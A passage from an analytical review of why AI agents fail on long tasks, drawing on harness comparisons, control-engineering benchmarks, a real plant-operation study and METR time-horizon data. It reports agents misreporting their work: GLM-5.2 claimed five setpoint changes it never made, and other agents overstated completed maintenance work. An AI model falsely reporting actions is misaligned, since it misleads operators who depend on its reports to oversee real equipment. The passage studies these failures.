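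The survey's claim is persuasive where there is an independent check that takes little compute. With MAKER, a small model reached a million steps, which no plausible improvement in single-step accuracy would have achieved. On the WeaveBench games, Qwen 3.7-Plus with the auditing harness averaged 0.73, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 in plain Claude Code at 0.68. Yet recovery also depends on the model. With the harness, Qwen's use rose from 11 million to 34 million tokens per game task, while Claude's fell from 17 million to 11 million, probably because Claude passed more audits at the first attempt. A better model makes fewer errors and repairs them with fewer tokens, so the two explanations are hard to rank even in principle.

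### The same model in different harnesses

Li and colleagues ran six models on ten of AgencyBench's scenarios in three harnesses. One was their own, and the other two were the agent kits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for developers. Each score is the average share of requirements met.

| Model | AgencyBench's harness | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
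| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8% | 71.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 44.6% | 37.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8% | 54.4% | 43.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 18 points higher than GPT-5.2 in Anthropic's harness but 12 points lower in OpenAI's, so testing in only one harness would be misleading. Claude's scores vary by 24 points across harnesses, about as much as the gap between the best and worst models within any one harness, while Gemini's barely change. Li and colleagues suggest that Claude's training fits the tools and prompts of Anthropic's harness. With ten scenarios, differences of a few points mean little, but Claude's 20-point gain is harder to dismiss.

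More recent models show a similar reversal on ShellBench, a test by the OpenClaw Foundation, Hugging Face, the University of California, Berkeley, and others. Its everyday jobs involve emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, relaying a TechCrunch report, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of harness, which is further evidence against a general rule that recovery machinery matters most. But the harness mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones.

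The researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, and it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. An agent with a 65% chance of success on every task would succeed in all three runs on 27% of them, while one that always succeeded on the same 65% of tasks and failed the rest would do so on 65%. Retries and checks are most promising on tasks that an agent completes in only some runs, because it has shown that it can do them. The checks would need to cover more than the finished result, because about a tenth of the attempts that produced a generally correct result still broke a safety requirement, such as keeping a confidential token hidden.

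### What a gain from a harness says about the model

If a better harness raises a model's score without adding facts or tools, the same model must already have been able to take every step that the new runs required. The old score was therefore a limit of the model and harness together, and shouldn't be quoted as the most the model could do. The same applies to the new score, since a better harness may raise it again.

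The gain does not show which weakness the harness made up for, since a record of requirements can restore a forgotten constraint, a manager can improve the order of the work, and a shell can let the model look up a fact. The gain also does not show that the model has become coherent. In Ma and colleagues' system, one model plays all three roles, and the harness ensures that no role has to handle the whole history. Without the harness, the model will lose track as before.

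Such a harness would help with some of the tank agent's three failures more than others. The manager would keep the 1.8-metre limit on its list, and an auditor that ran the controller with the outlet partly blocked would see the water reach 1.87 metres and reject the design. If the agent tuned before identifying the tank, an audit could reveal the mistake, but the 170 trial runs would already be used up unless the audit came early. The wrong valve model would probably go undetected, because the auditor shares the executor's gap in knowledge and would have no reason to test the valve away from its usual opening.

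## Evidence from control engineering: designing controllers and running plants

In control engineering, textbooks describe most of the methods and a simulator can check whether a design works. An agent that knows the right method and still fails is therefore easier to recognise than in most fields. The basic tool is the feedback controller, a rule that compares a measurement with a target and acts on the difference, called the error. The most common type, the PID controller, would set the tank's valve by adding three terms:

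valve opening = *Kp* × error + *Ki* × accumulated error + *Kd* × rate of change of the error

The first term opens the valve further the lower the water is. The second keeps opening it for as long as the level stays too low, and the third eases it back when the level rises quickly. *Kp*, *Ki* and *Kd* are the gains. If they are too low, the water takes too long to reach the target, and if they are too high, it overshoots or swings up and down. Someone who knows the formula may still need many trials to find good gains.

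### From textbook questions to simulated designs

Early tests required textbook answers. In 2024, Kevian and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on ControlBench, their benchmark of 147 undergraduate problems, and Claude 3 Opus did best. Most of the problems concern simple linear systems whose dynamics do not change over time, so Zhou, Xie and colleagues consider the benchmark too easy to separate current models (*Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design*, 2026).

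*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 tasks that require working designs in nine engineering fields. Eighteen of the tasks are in control. A simulator tests each design against requirements such as how fast a controller must respond and how far it may overshoot. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall pass rate, 34.4%, and passed 35.2% of its attempts at the control tasks. GPT-4o passed 15.7% overall and 18.5% in control. Even o3 was inconsistent, passing all three attempts on only 61% of the tasks that it passed at least once.

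The researchers also labelled the failures of three models by cause. Missing domain knowledge and violated constraints together accounted for 55% to 67% of the labels, and arithmetic errors for at most 9%. But the constraint category includes missed performance limits, and any design that fails the simulation has missed some requirement. A model that lost track of a limit would therefore get the same label as one that lacked the knowledge to meet it.

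o3 did much better when it could read its evaluation results and revise its design, passing almost 60% of a 71-task subset after ten rounds. It must have already known enough to solve many of the tasks it had first failed, or have used the logs to work out what it was missing. However, the models still failed the tasks on analogue circuits after ten rounds.

### Choosing the gains

Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark, CoDyControlBench, dates from August 2026 and tests current or recent models on harder systems. It has 132 simulated plants with up to six degrees of freedom (independent motions that the controller must manage at once). The model receives the plant's equations and a code template. It gets three attempts and receives measurements of the plant's response after each. A controller passes if every motion stays within 2% of its target throughout the last second of a five-second simulation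 and none overshoots by more than 100%.

For each plant, the models had to design a PID controller and a sliding-mode controller, which uses the plant's equations to force the system onto a chosen path towards the target and keep it there.

| Model | All designs | PID | Sliding mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% | 86.1% | 94.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3% | 75.0% | 89.6% |
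| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.0% | 40.2% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1% | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.0% | 34.6% | 65.4% |

Engineers usually find PID control easier, but five of the six models did clearly better with sliding-mode control. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the sliding-mode template gave the models an explicit algebraic structure to fill in, whereas PID gains have to be found by trial and error, and the models had only three attempts.

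Success also fell as plants gained more degrees of freedom. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time with one degree of freedom and 80% of the time with six, while the three weakest models passed less than 40% of the time with five or six. The scoring explains some of the decline, because every motion has to pass, just as every step in a long chain has to succeed. If a model got each motion right 96% of the time, and errors were independent, it would pass on 78% of plants with six degrees of freedom.

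The researchers compared designs by the best model, GPT-5.5, and the worst, Qwen, for plants with at least four degrees of freedom, where GPT-5.5 passed 91.0% of the time and Qwen 33.1%. Both nearly always wrote code that ran, but GPT-5.5 used higher gains, with a median *Kp* of 78 and a median *Ki* of 22, compared with 8 and 4 for Qwen. Only 0.2% of Qwen's controllers became unstable, but 68.3% finished too far from the target.

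A rough calculation shows why low gains have this effect. Suppose the controller has to push a spring of stiffness *k* to a fixed position, and ignore the spring's inertia and damping. The proportional term leaves an error of *k* / (*k* + *Kp*) of the target, which the integral term then reduces:

remaining error after *t* seconds = *k* / (*k* + *Kp*) × e^(−*Ki* × *t* / (*k* + *Kp*))

With a stiffness of 3, the error after four seconds is 6.4% with Qwen's gains and 1.2% with GPT-5.5's. Only GPT-5.5's is within the 2% limit.

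High gains can cause overshoot, and GPT-5.5 capped the controller's output in 98% of its designs to prevent this. Qwen did so in 21% and mostly avoided oscillation by keeping the gains low. GPT-5.5's first gains were already higher than those Qwen reached on its third attempt. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models applied their knowledge of control design. Qwen knew the formula but seems to have lacked a practitioner's sense of how large the gains should be and which safeguards make high gains usable. With only three attempts, it also had little chance to search for better gains.

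The researchers tried to teach this sense to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had passed none of the tasks. They trained two copies on the same 599 tuning episodes. One copy was trained on GPT-5.5's controllers and short explanations. The other was also trained on GPT-5.5's reasoning about how the plant had responded and what to change next. With ten attempts and a looser 5% tolerance, the first copy passed 50% of the tasks with one degree of freedom and 3% of those with six. The second passed 69% of each. It also brought a real robotic arm to its target in all three trials, while the first copy did so in one.

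The second copy trained on longer texts, which may account for part of its advantage. Still, examples of good controllers taught the small model much less than examples of how to interpret a response. That skill is hard to classify as only knowledge or only planning, because it is knowledge of a method for revising a plan.

### One hour to make a robot walk

In *ControlHarbor*, the November 2026 benchmark, agents had to do more of the job themselves. Its 44 tasks cover 13 simulated plants, from a pendulum to a line of 20 vehicles and a humanoid robot. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked in the Claude Code harness without network access. There were 330 sessions in total, each up to one hour long, and most models had three sessions per task. The controller had to be a readable program, so the rules excluded neural networks and the methods used to train them.

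To pass, a controller must meet the task's requirement in at least 90% of starting conditions. If the task also specifies changes to the plant, such as weaker motors, the controller must reach 90% on each changed version, not just on average.

Overall, 215 of the 330 sessions passed, but the pass rate depended heavily on the plant. On the ten easier plants, 123 of 131 sessions passed. On the three simulated robots that have to hop or walk (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker that moves in a flat plane, and the humanoid), 92 of 199 passed.

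For these robots, the researchers compared the agents' designs with learned controllers, which are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. During training in the simulator, each network received a numerical reward when the robot made progress without falling. The humanoid's network had been trained for 1.8 million steps. To match a learned controller, an agent's design had to move the robot a set distance and earn at least 90% of the network's average reward.

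| Robot | Sessions that matched it | Best agent design's reward | Learned controller's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 of 9 | 3,450 | 3,532 |
| Walker | 3 of 9 | 5,265 | 4,701 |
| Humanoid | 3 of 9 | 6,315 | 5,579 |

The best designs matched or beat the networks, but most sessions did not produce a design that good. Each network comes from a single training run, so the table does not show that agents can beat reinforcement learning in general.

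The three successful humanoid designs were also fragile. When the researchers made the motors 20% weaker, none of the three stayed upright and moved forward in any of 16 trials. A torso 20% heavier had no effect on one design but made the other two fail almost every time.

A separate humanoid task required the controller to cope with a heavier torso, less friction, weaker motors, stronger gravity and a push. Two of nine sessions passed, and their controllers succeeded in at least 94% of trials under every change. The robot had to cover only 8 metres instead of 15, though with the same reward. A network trained on randomly varied physics and pushes failed the task.

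Both robust designs used SIMBICON, a published method in which the robot steps through a cycle of poses and corrects its balance by where it places its feet. One of the fragile designs used it too. The models therefore knew a method that could withstand weaker motors, but they made the design robust only when the task required it. An experienced engineer might have checked for weaker motors without being told, so the fragile designs could reflect a lack of tacit judgement. But the agents had an hour, and any design that missed the stated requirement would score zero, so it was sensible to spend the hour on that requirement.

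Agents did not always design robust controllers, even when the task specified robustness. One task required the humanoid to survive a push of 100 newtons in 90% of trials. The best agent design survived 67.5%, while a network trained on pushes, noise and delay survived 95%.

### Why five good trials prove little

The agents could check their controllers with the official grader on five visible starting conditions, but for the walking robots the final grade came from 40 hidden ones. Five successes in a row are weak evidence. If a controller fails in a share *f* of all starting conditions, it passes *n* random trials in a row with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability equal to 0.05 and solve for *f*:

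*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A controller that passes all five visible trials could still fail in up to 45% of starting conditions, at 95% confidence. With 40 clean trials, that upper bound falls to 7.2%. An agent would need 29 clean trials to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 10%.

Suppose a walking design falls in 30% of starting conditions. It has a 17% chance of passing all five visible trials, but only about a 0.3% chance of passing at least 36 of the 40 hidden ones. An agent that tries many designs and submits the first to pass all five visible trials will often submit a bad one.

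In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the agent's last check on the visible conditions had reached the 90% mark, which required all five trials to succeed. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the formula is standard statistics. The simulator was installed in the agent's workspace, so the agent could probably have run more trials from starting conditions it chose. More likely, these agents planned too little testing or did not apply what they knew about small samples when deciding to submit.

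### What happened in the failed sessions

The researchers sorted the 115 failures by result:

| Result | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Met the requirement in fewer than half of the hidden trials | 57 |
| Passed on the original plant but missed on one changed version | 20 |
| Narrowly missed the requirement | 19 |
| Took too long to grade | 14 |
| Missed only the reward threshold | 5 |

The session records rule out some causes, although these results do not identify the actual ones. The agents knew suitable methods. On the easier plants they went straight to the standard design and usually stayed with it. On the walking robots they tried several published approaches, switching when one stalled. SIMBICON designs passed in 43 of 71 sessions, and designs based on foot placement passed in 20 of 42. The claim that agents know textbook designs but cannot make them work therefore fits only the walking robots,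 and even there about half of these attempts succeeded.

Some agents chose badly among the methods they knew. In 14 sessions on the walking robots, the agent submitted a controller that simulates many possible futures before each movement. Such a controller can work well, but all 14 exceeded the grader's time limit. This looks like a planning error, since a timing test could have revealed the problem before the agent spent the session on the design.

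A lack of time or persistence is harder to rule out. In passing sessions, the agent worked for a median of 25 minutes and ran a median of 23 programs of its own. In failing sessions, the medians were 51 minutes and 40 programs. The failing agents kept searching until the hour was nearly over, so they did not give up early, but some might have succeeded with more time. Better tools for tuning parameters would probably not have helped much, since 63% of the sessions that used the available automatic tuner passed, compared with 66% of those that did not.

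One comparison is close to a supply test. In some sessions, the agent started with a controller that a different model had written and that already passed the next easier humanoid task.

| Humanoid task | Passed from scratch | Passed from an earlier controller |
|---|---|---|
| Walk 3 metres | 5 of 9 | not tested |
| Walk 8 metres | 4 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| Walk 15 metres | 2 of 10 | 7 of 9 |

A working controller gives an agent knowledge (suitable gains), a plan (a chosen method) and finished work, which shortens the remaining job. If an agent worked through the three tasks in separate sessions at these rates, it would reach 15 metres in 5/9 × 7/8 × 7/9, or 38%, of attempts. Agents that attempted the whole job in one hour reached that distance in 20% of attempts. The difference might come from the extra two hours, the fresh start in each session or the small number of runs. The researchers do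 not know whether the unsolved tasks are beyond the agents' ability or only beyond what they can do in one hour from an empty file.

Agents also passed all 27 sessions with a soft arm that bends under air pressure and responds with a lag, a plant that control textbooks seldom cover. In the version that varied the arm's behaviour, seven of nine sessions produced a controller that measured how strongly each air chamber acted and corrected for it. These agents avoided the mistake of the tank agent that tuned its controller before identifying the plant. This way of correcting the controller already exists in soft-robotics research, so the result shows that the models' knowledge extends beyond standard textbooks, but not that they can invent a method.

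All three models come from Anthropic, so the results can't be used to compare them with other companies' models. Most cells hold three sessions, which is too few to estimate success rates precisely. The results also predate Claude Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic reports a large gain in robot manipulation.

The sessions provide even less evidence about coherence over long jobs. The median session involved 40 to 55 tool calls, depending on the model, and produced one file that the agent could reread at any time. The instructions fitted on a few pages, and a single program checked most of them. An agent that loses track of a constraint after three days of work might have had no trouble here. *ControlHarbor* therefore gives good evidence that agents know many control methods, and some evidence that they test and choose among them poorly, but it hardly tests whether they stay coherent over long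 tasks.

### Running a real air-handling plant

Operating a plant, unlike designing its controller, means adjusting the setpoints (target values) of controllers that are already running. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents do this on a real plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. They made 14 runs, most with GLM-5.2 and some with GPT-5.6 Sol.

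In eight runs, the agent had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly more humid. In the other six, it had to raise the chamber's temperature by 0.6 °C. Every ten minutes, the harness prompted the agent to continue. A separate program, the safety layer, checked each command against a list of allowed setpoints and limits before passing it to the plant.

The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight humidity runs reached it within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs did within 57 to 65 minutes. Both failed runs started on working days with a chamber still warm from other experiments, so the band may have been out of reach. The successful runs did not require elaborate planning. In one humidity run, raising a single setpoint from 5% to 6% was enough.

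The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on step size. These refusals are a poor measure of the agents' competence, because Joo and Kim did not tell them which setpoint they could use or what the limits were. Eleven of the 15 disallowed setpoints were for the chilled water, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the temperature of the supply air. The limit on total change allowed the chamber to warm by only about 0.5 °C, so an agent aiming for the full 0.6 °C was likely to reach it. One agent did handle this limit badly, as it kept requesting more change after reaching it, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

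The most revealing failure was the other unsuccessful temperature run, in which GLM-5.2 issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes. Four of the reports included values that it claimed to have read back from the plant. On the two occasions when it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant.

Loss of coherence explains this run better than missing knowledge or a bad plan. The agent knew which setpoint to change and had decided to change it, but it lost track of whether it had done so. The 14 runs averaged about four commands each, so agents can lose coherence even in a task that requires few steps over many hours.

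Agents reported changes they had not made in at least four of the 14 runs. Joo and Kim also had two language models check each factual claim against the evidence the agent had at that point. In GLM-5.2's runs, 24% to 68% of claims had no support, compared with 4% to 19% in the runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data at every turn. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges, but the other, Claude Opus 5.5, gave very similar scores for each run.

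A small change to the harness seemed to reduce unsupported claims. In two of GLM-5.2's runs, the harness put the current readings into every prompt and asked again when the agent replied without using a tool. In these runs, 31% to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs, though the two runs were also shorter.

Agents also falsely reported success in IBM's AssetOpsBench (2025), which tests them on maintenance work for industrial equipment such as chillers. IBM's researchers classified just under a third of the failures as poor recovery from errors, the largest group, and just under a quarter as overstating what the agent had completed. Recovery can fail because the agent lacks knowledge or a better plan, but an agent that reports unfinished work as finished has lost track of the state of the job or misreported it.

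A safety layer can block dangerous commands, but it doesn't check whether the permitted ones will work. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulation to check this. After a fault, agents propose a recovery, and the system tests it against the plant's limits and physics before acting. If the agents find nothing acceptable in time, a safety system takes over. In tests on simulations of a mixing unit and a chemical reactor, small models such as GPT-4o-mini found valid recoveries quickly enough for both.

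### What a description of the plant adds

Joo and Kim also ran one of the few tests that give models local facts about a working plant. They built nine tasks from the plant's records, such as interpreting a misleading label or diagnosing a past breakdown, and gave them to four open-weight models with between 9 billion and about 750 billion parameters. The supplied text, about 45,000 characters long, described the sensors and their known faults, the links between machines, and lessons from earlier incidents. The score is roughly the share of correct points in the answer.

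| What the models received besides the plant's data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Names and units only | 0.57 |
| Names and units, with documents to search | 0.60 |
| Names and units, with the description in shuffled order | 0.69 |
| Names and units, with the description in normal order | 0.78 |

The description also raised the share of answers that avoided the most tempting mistake from 60.5% to 80.2%. The smallest model with the description scored higher than the largest without it, so on these tasks, giving the smallest model local facts helped more than switching to a model about 80 times its size.

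The shuffled version, which contains the same sentences, produced a little over half of the gain. This suggests that the facts account for about that much of the gain and their arrangement for the rest. The gain also depended on whether the description contained the answer. The share of models avoiding the mistake rose by 45 to 70 points in three tasks whose answers the description stated, but changed by +13 and −3 points in two diagnosis tasks whose lessons it left out. These models used the facts they were given but did not get better at diagnosis in general.

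The searchable documents contained more information than the description but barely helped, because the models used the search tool in only 21 of 108 trials. In another experiment, the researchers removed the lesson of a past incident from the prompt but left it in the plant's journal. Scores fell by about 0.20 on a scale where 1 is normally full marks, and the models searched in only 4 of 24 trials. The scores recovered when the researchers put that journal entry into the prompt.

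An agent can therefore fail because it lacks a fact that it could have found with one search. This is a knowledge problem, because the fact is missing from the agent's context, and also a planning problem, because the agent did not plan a search for it. In a real plant, the operator can put a short description in every prompt but not the whole journal. At this plant, the journal and the other documents already total about 1.5 million characters.

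### Specialised tools in a simulated substation

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) studied what tools add to a model's knowledge by giving five models 81 security tasks on simulated electrical substations. Some tasks involved reading configuration files, while others involved analysing recorded network traffic or operating simulated equipment. The study compared agents working mainly through a general command line with agents that also had tools made for the industrial protocols that substations use.

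The specialised tools raised the reported success rate from 58.1% to 77.8%. The paper's results for individual models average about 65% and 83%, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gain is similar. The gain was largest when agents had to operate equipment, with the average over the five models rising from 41% to 79%. For configuration files, the average rose from 78% to 93%.

Keppler and colleagues conclude that the models know the terminology but struggle with sequential reasoning and with keeping track of a system's state. The experiment does not establish this, because the specialised tools also supply knowledge of how to issue a valid command. The researchers report that agents with the tools failed less often through guessing at commands. A model may know what every part of a substation is called but not know how to word a request that the equipment will accept.

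The shortness of the runs also counts against the researchers' explanation. The median run lasted between 25 and 65 seconds, depending on the model, which leaves little time to lose track of anything. Some agents got stuck repeating themselves when a tool returned unfamiliar data or failed without a message, but a lack of knowledge could also explain this if the agents couldn't interpret the tool's response.

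The tools may still have helped with coherence, because one call can replace several commands and leave fewer chances for a mistake. A third condition, in which agents received a manual with the correct commands but had to issue each one through the command line, would help separate the two effects. Any gain from the manual would come mainly from knowledge, and any further gain from the tools would come from fewer steps and clearer replies.

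## What each explanation predicts for later models

The experiments described so far mostly test one generation of models at a time. Comparing generations adds another kind of evidence, because each explanation predicts that a different set of tasks will improve first.

If knowledge is the main limit, models should improve most in the areas their new training data covers. Adding plant manuals to a model's training, for example, should produce large gains in plant work and small ones elsewhere. Giving documents to an older or smaller model should also help it catch up, as when the smallest model in Joo and Kim's tests beat the largest after reading a description of the plant. As new models learn more procedures in training, expert instructions like those in SkillsBench should help them less.

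If planning is the main limit, progress should come from search and reinforcement learning. A reward at the end of a task can teach a model that a step with no immediate benefit, such as identifying the tank before tuning, was worth taking. The largest gains should therefore come on tasks where feedback is delayed.

If coherence is the main limit, a small improvement per step should sharply increase the length of tasks agents can complete in many fields at once, because agents in most fields read files, issue commands and check results. Halving a constant error rate would double the task length agents can manage at a given success rate, for instance from 60 to 120 minutes at 50% success and from 19 to 39 minutes at 80%.

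| Main limit | What should improve in later models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Fields with new training data, and any field where the agent gets good documents | Similar gains in fields with rich and poor data, or long tasks that still fail with every fact supplied |
| Planning | Tasks with delayed feedback, after more reinforcement learning or search | Equal gains where feedback is immediate, or little benefit from a correct plan |
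| Coherence | Long tasks in many fields, with the 80% horizon rising alongside the 50% one | Fewer errors per step without longer tasks, or gains confined to one field |

Reinforcement learning makes the explanations harder to compare because it can improve abilities other than planning. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, earlier mistakes affected other models but not those trained to reason. A gain that follows more reinforcement learning is therefore evidence for the planning explanation only if it is larger on tasks where planning is harder.

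### METR's series and its upper end

METR's time horizons are the longest series for comparing generations. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the figures up to Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the last one:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
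| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later data supported this. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows a later edition of METR's results, with a doubling time of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. The table shows similarly fast growth, with the horizon increasing 18-fold in the 14 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, or doubling every 3.4 months.

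In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps the parameters of a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). When horizons double every 3.5 months, a 20% cut amounts to about five weeks of progress, so the correction hardly affects the trend.

The lack of long tasks is a bigger problem. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models now complete some of the hardest. Of the 228 tasks in the current set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those. In February, METR (2026) considered this set nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The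 95% confidence interval for that model runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate.

Mythos Preview was still the last model on the chart in October, when Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the data. In November, METR was among the outside testers of Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, but the article gives no time horizon for the model. So METR's series cannot yet show whether the models of late 2026 follow the trend.

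### What has driven the trend

METR's researchers have attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Greater reliability fits the coherence explanation, but adapting to a mistake can require making a new plan as well as repeating the same step more carefully.

The 80% horizon is a more specific test. METR finds that it has grown at a very similar rate to the 50% horizon, as the coherence explanation predicts. But the two did not rise together with every generation. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon at the time, while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, as The Decoder pointed out in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude Opus 4.6 then raised both.

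Results from a single generation of models are weak evidence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares METR's usual method, which fits a separate slope for each model, with one that uses the same slope for all 26. A shared slope fixes the ratio between the two horizons, so they must rise together. The shared-slope method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better on 11 of 12 measures. Real differences between models in this ratio are therefore hard to detect. A general increase in knowledge could also raise both horizons together, as long as it helped on both short and long tasks.

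Other results from the same data fit random slips less well. METR runs each agent on each task about six times. If every run had a 50% chance of success and slips were independent, all six would have the same result only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian expected about 60% of agent-task pairs to have unanimous results if only the time a task takes a person mattered, but 83% did. So agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as they would if they lacked a fact or consistently planned badly. Slips could produce the same pattern only if some tasks had far more chances to slip than others that take a person equally long.

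Repeated runs can also help show whether agents become less reliable during a task, which METR's usual curve cannot. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, derives a simple test. If an agent's risk of failure per minute is constant, doing a one-hour task twice exposes it to the same total risk as doing a two-hour task once. Its chance of succeeding both times should therefore equal its chance of succeeding once on the longer task. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, provided the mix of risks is the same at every length. If risk builds up late in a task, two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run, because neither reaches the dangerous part. In general,

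chance of two successes at length *t* = chance of one success at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*

where *k* is 1 for a constant risk and above 1 for a rising one. With a *k* of 2, succeeding twice at one hour is as hard as succeeding once at 1 hour 25 minutes.

Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that requires four successes in a row. This requirement shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 on average. A constant risk would have shortened it by a factor of 4. The smaller reduction means *k* would be about 1.6, which implies that risk rises during a task. Zhao's own estimates for five frontier models in METR's original data also point to a rising risk. In the newer data, whether the estimates point to a rising risk depends on how METR obtained the human times.

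A rising risk would be consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors become more frequent as a run goes on. If later models no longer have this problem, their *k* should move towards 1. But Zhao warns that *k* can also exceed 1 when human time is a rough measure of difficulty, and that faults shared by runs launched together would also bias *k* upwards. A cleaner experiment would test agents on the same task at several lengths.

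Newer models seem to make fewer slips on short chains of reasoning. Gould and Ward estimated GPT-5.5's time horizon without written reasoning at just over three minutes. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts GPT-6 Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a level Gould and Ward had expected around the end of the decade. Astra improved clearly on tasks that require several dependent steps but little outside knowledge, such as following a chain of look-ups. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Neither figure is comparable with METR's horizons for agents.

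The evidence about planning is less direct. The faster doubling since 2024 coincides with the arrival of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which fits the planning explanation. But METR's tasks rarely test planning under scarcity. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself admits few of them involve a limited resource or punish mistakes. On these tasks, an agent like the one that wasted 170 of its 200 trial runs could often just try again. CEO-Bench tests the planning explanation's prediction more directly, because spending there pays off only after a delay. The few models that made money on it were recent, but one benchmark with three runs per model is not enough to measure a trend.

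### Do horizons grow in every field?

A common cause should produce similar growth in different fields. In a study across domains, METR found that the length of tasks agents can complete grew exponentially outside software too, at broadly similar rates but from very different starting levels. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also found rapid growth for cybersecurity tasks, and its newest results in May 2026 were above its earlier trend.

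A field's rate of improvement and its current level may have different causes. Computer use trails software by a factor of 40 to 100, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, computer use would be about three to four years behind while improving just as fast. Better coherence could drive the growth in both fields while a problem specific to one, such as weak perception, keeps its level low. The similar rates therefore support the coherence explanation, but they don't show that coherence is the main limit in every field.

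Cybersecurity is also similar to software work, since in both, agents mostly write code and issue commands, and a program can often check the result. Success on other kinds of work may depend less on task length. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a task takes humans predicted success poorly in video understanding, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically useful tasks. If length barely affects success on a kind of task, errors that accumulate with length can't be the main cause of failure there.

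A comparison of two successive models can cover more fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores for that model and its predecessor, Fable 5.1. To compare the gains, suppose that each score is a success rate and that each task is a chain of steps with a constant risk of a fatal error. The error formula then gives the factor by which the horizon grew:

growth in horizon = ln(old success rate) / ln(new success rate)

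The number of steps cancels out, so tests with tasks of different lengths can be compared.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Implied growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo Sim (robot manipulation) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 3.0 times |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 2.2 times |
| Remote Labor Index (knowledge work) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 1.9 times |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 1.7 times |
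| FrontierSWE v2 (software) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.6 times |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 1.6 times |

Apart from the robots, these factors are fairly close together, which is roughly what the coherence explanation predicts. But some of the gains may come from abilities unrelated to long chains of steps. On a test of reading charts without tools, the score rose from 44.8% to 73.4%. On AA-Briefcase, whose projects take people weeks, the rubric score rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. If better coherence had been the main change, the long projects should have improved more than the charts.

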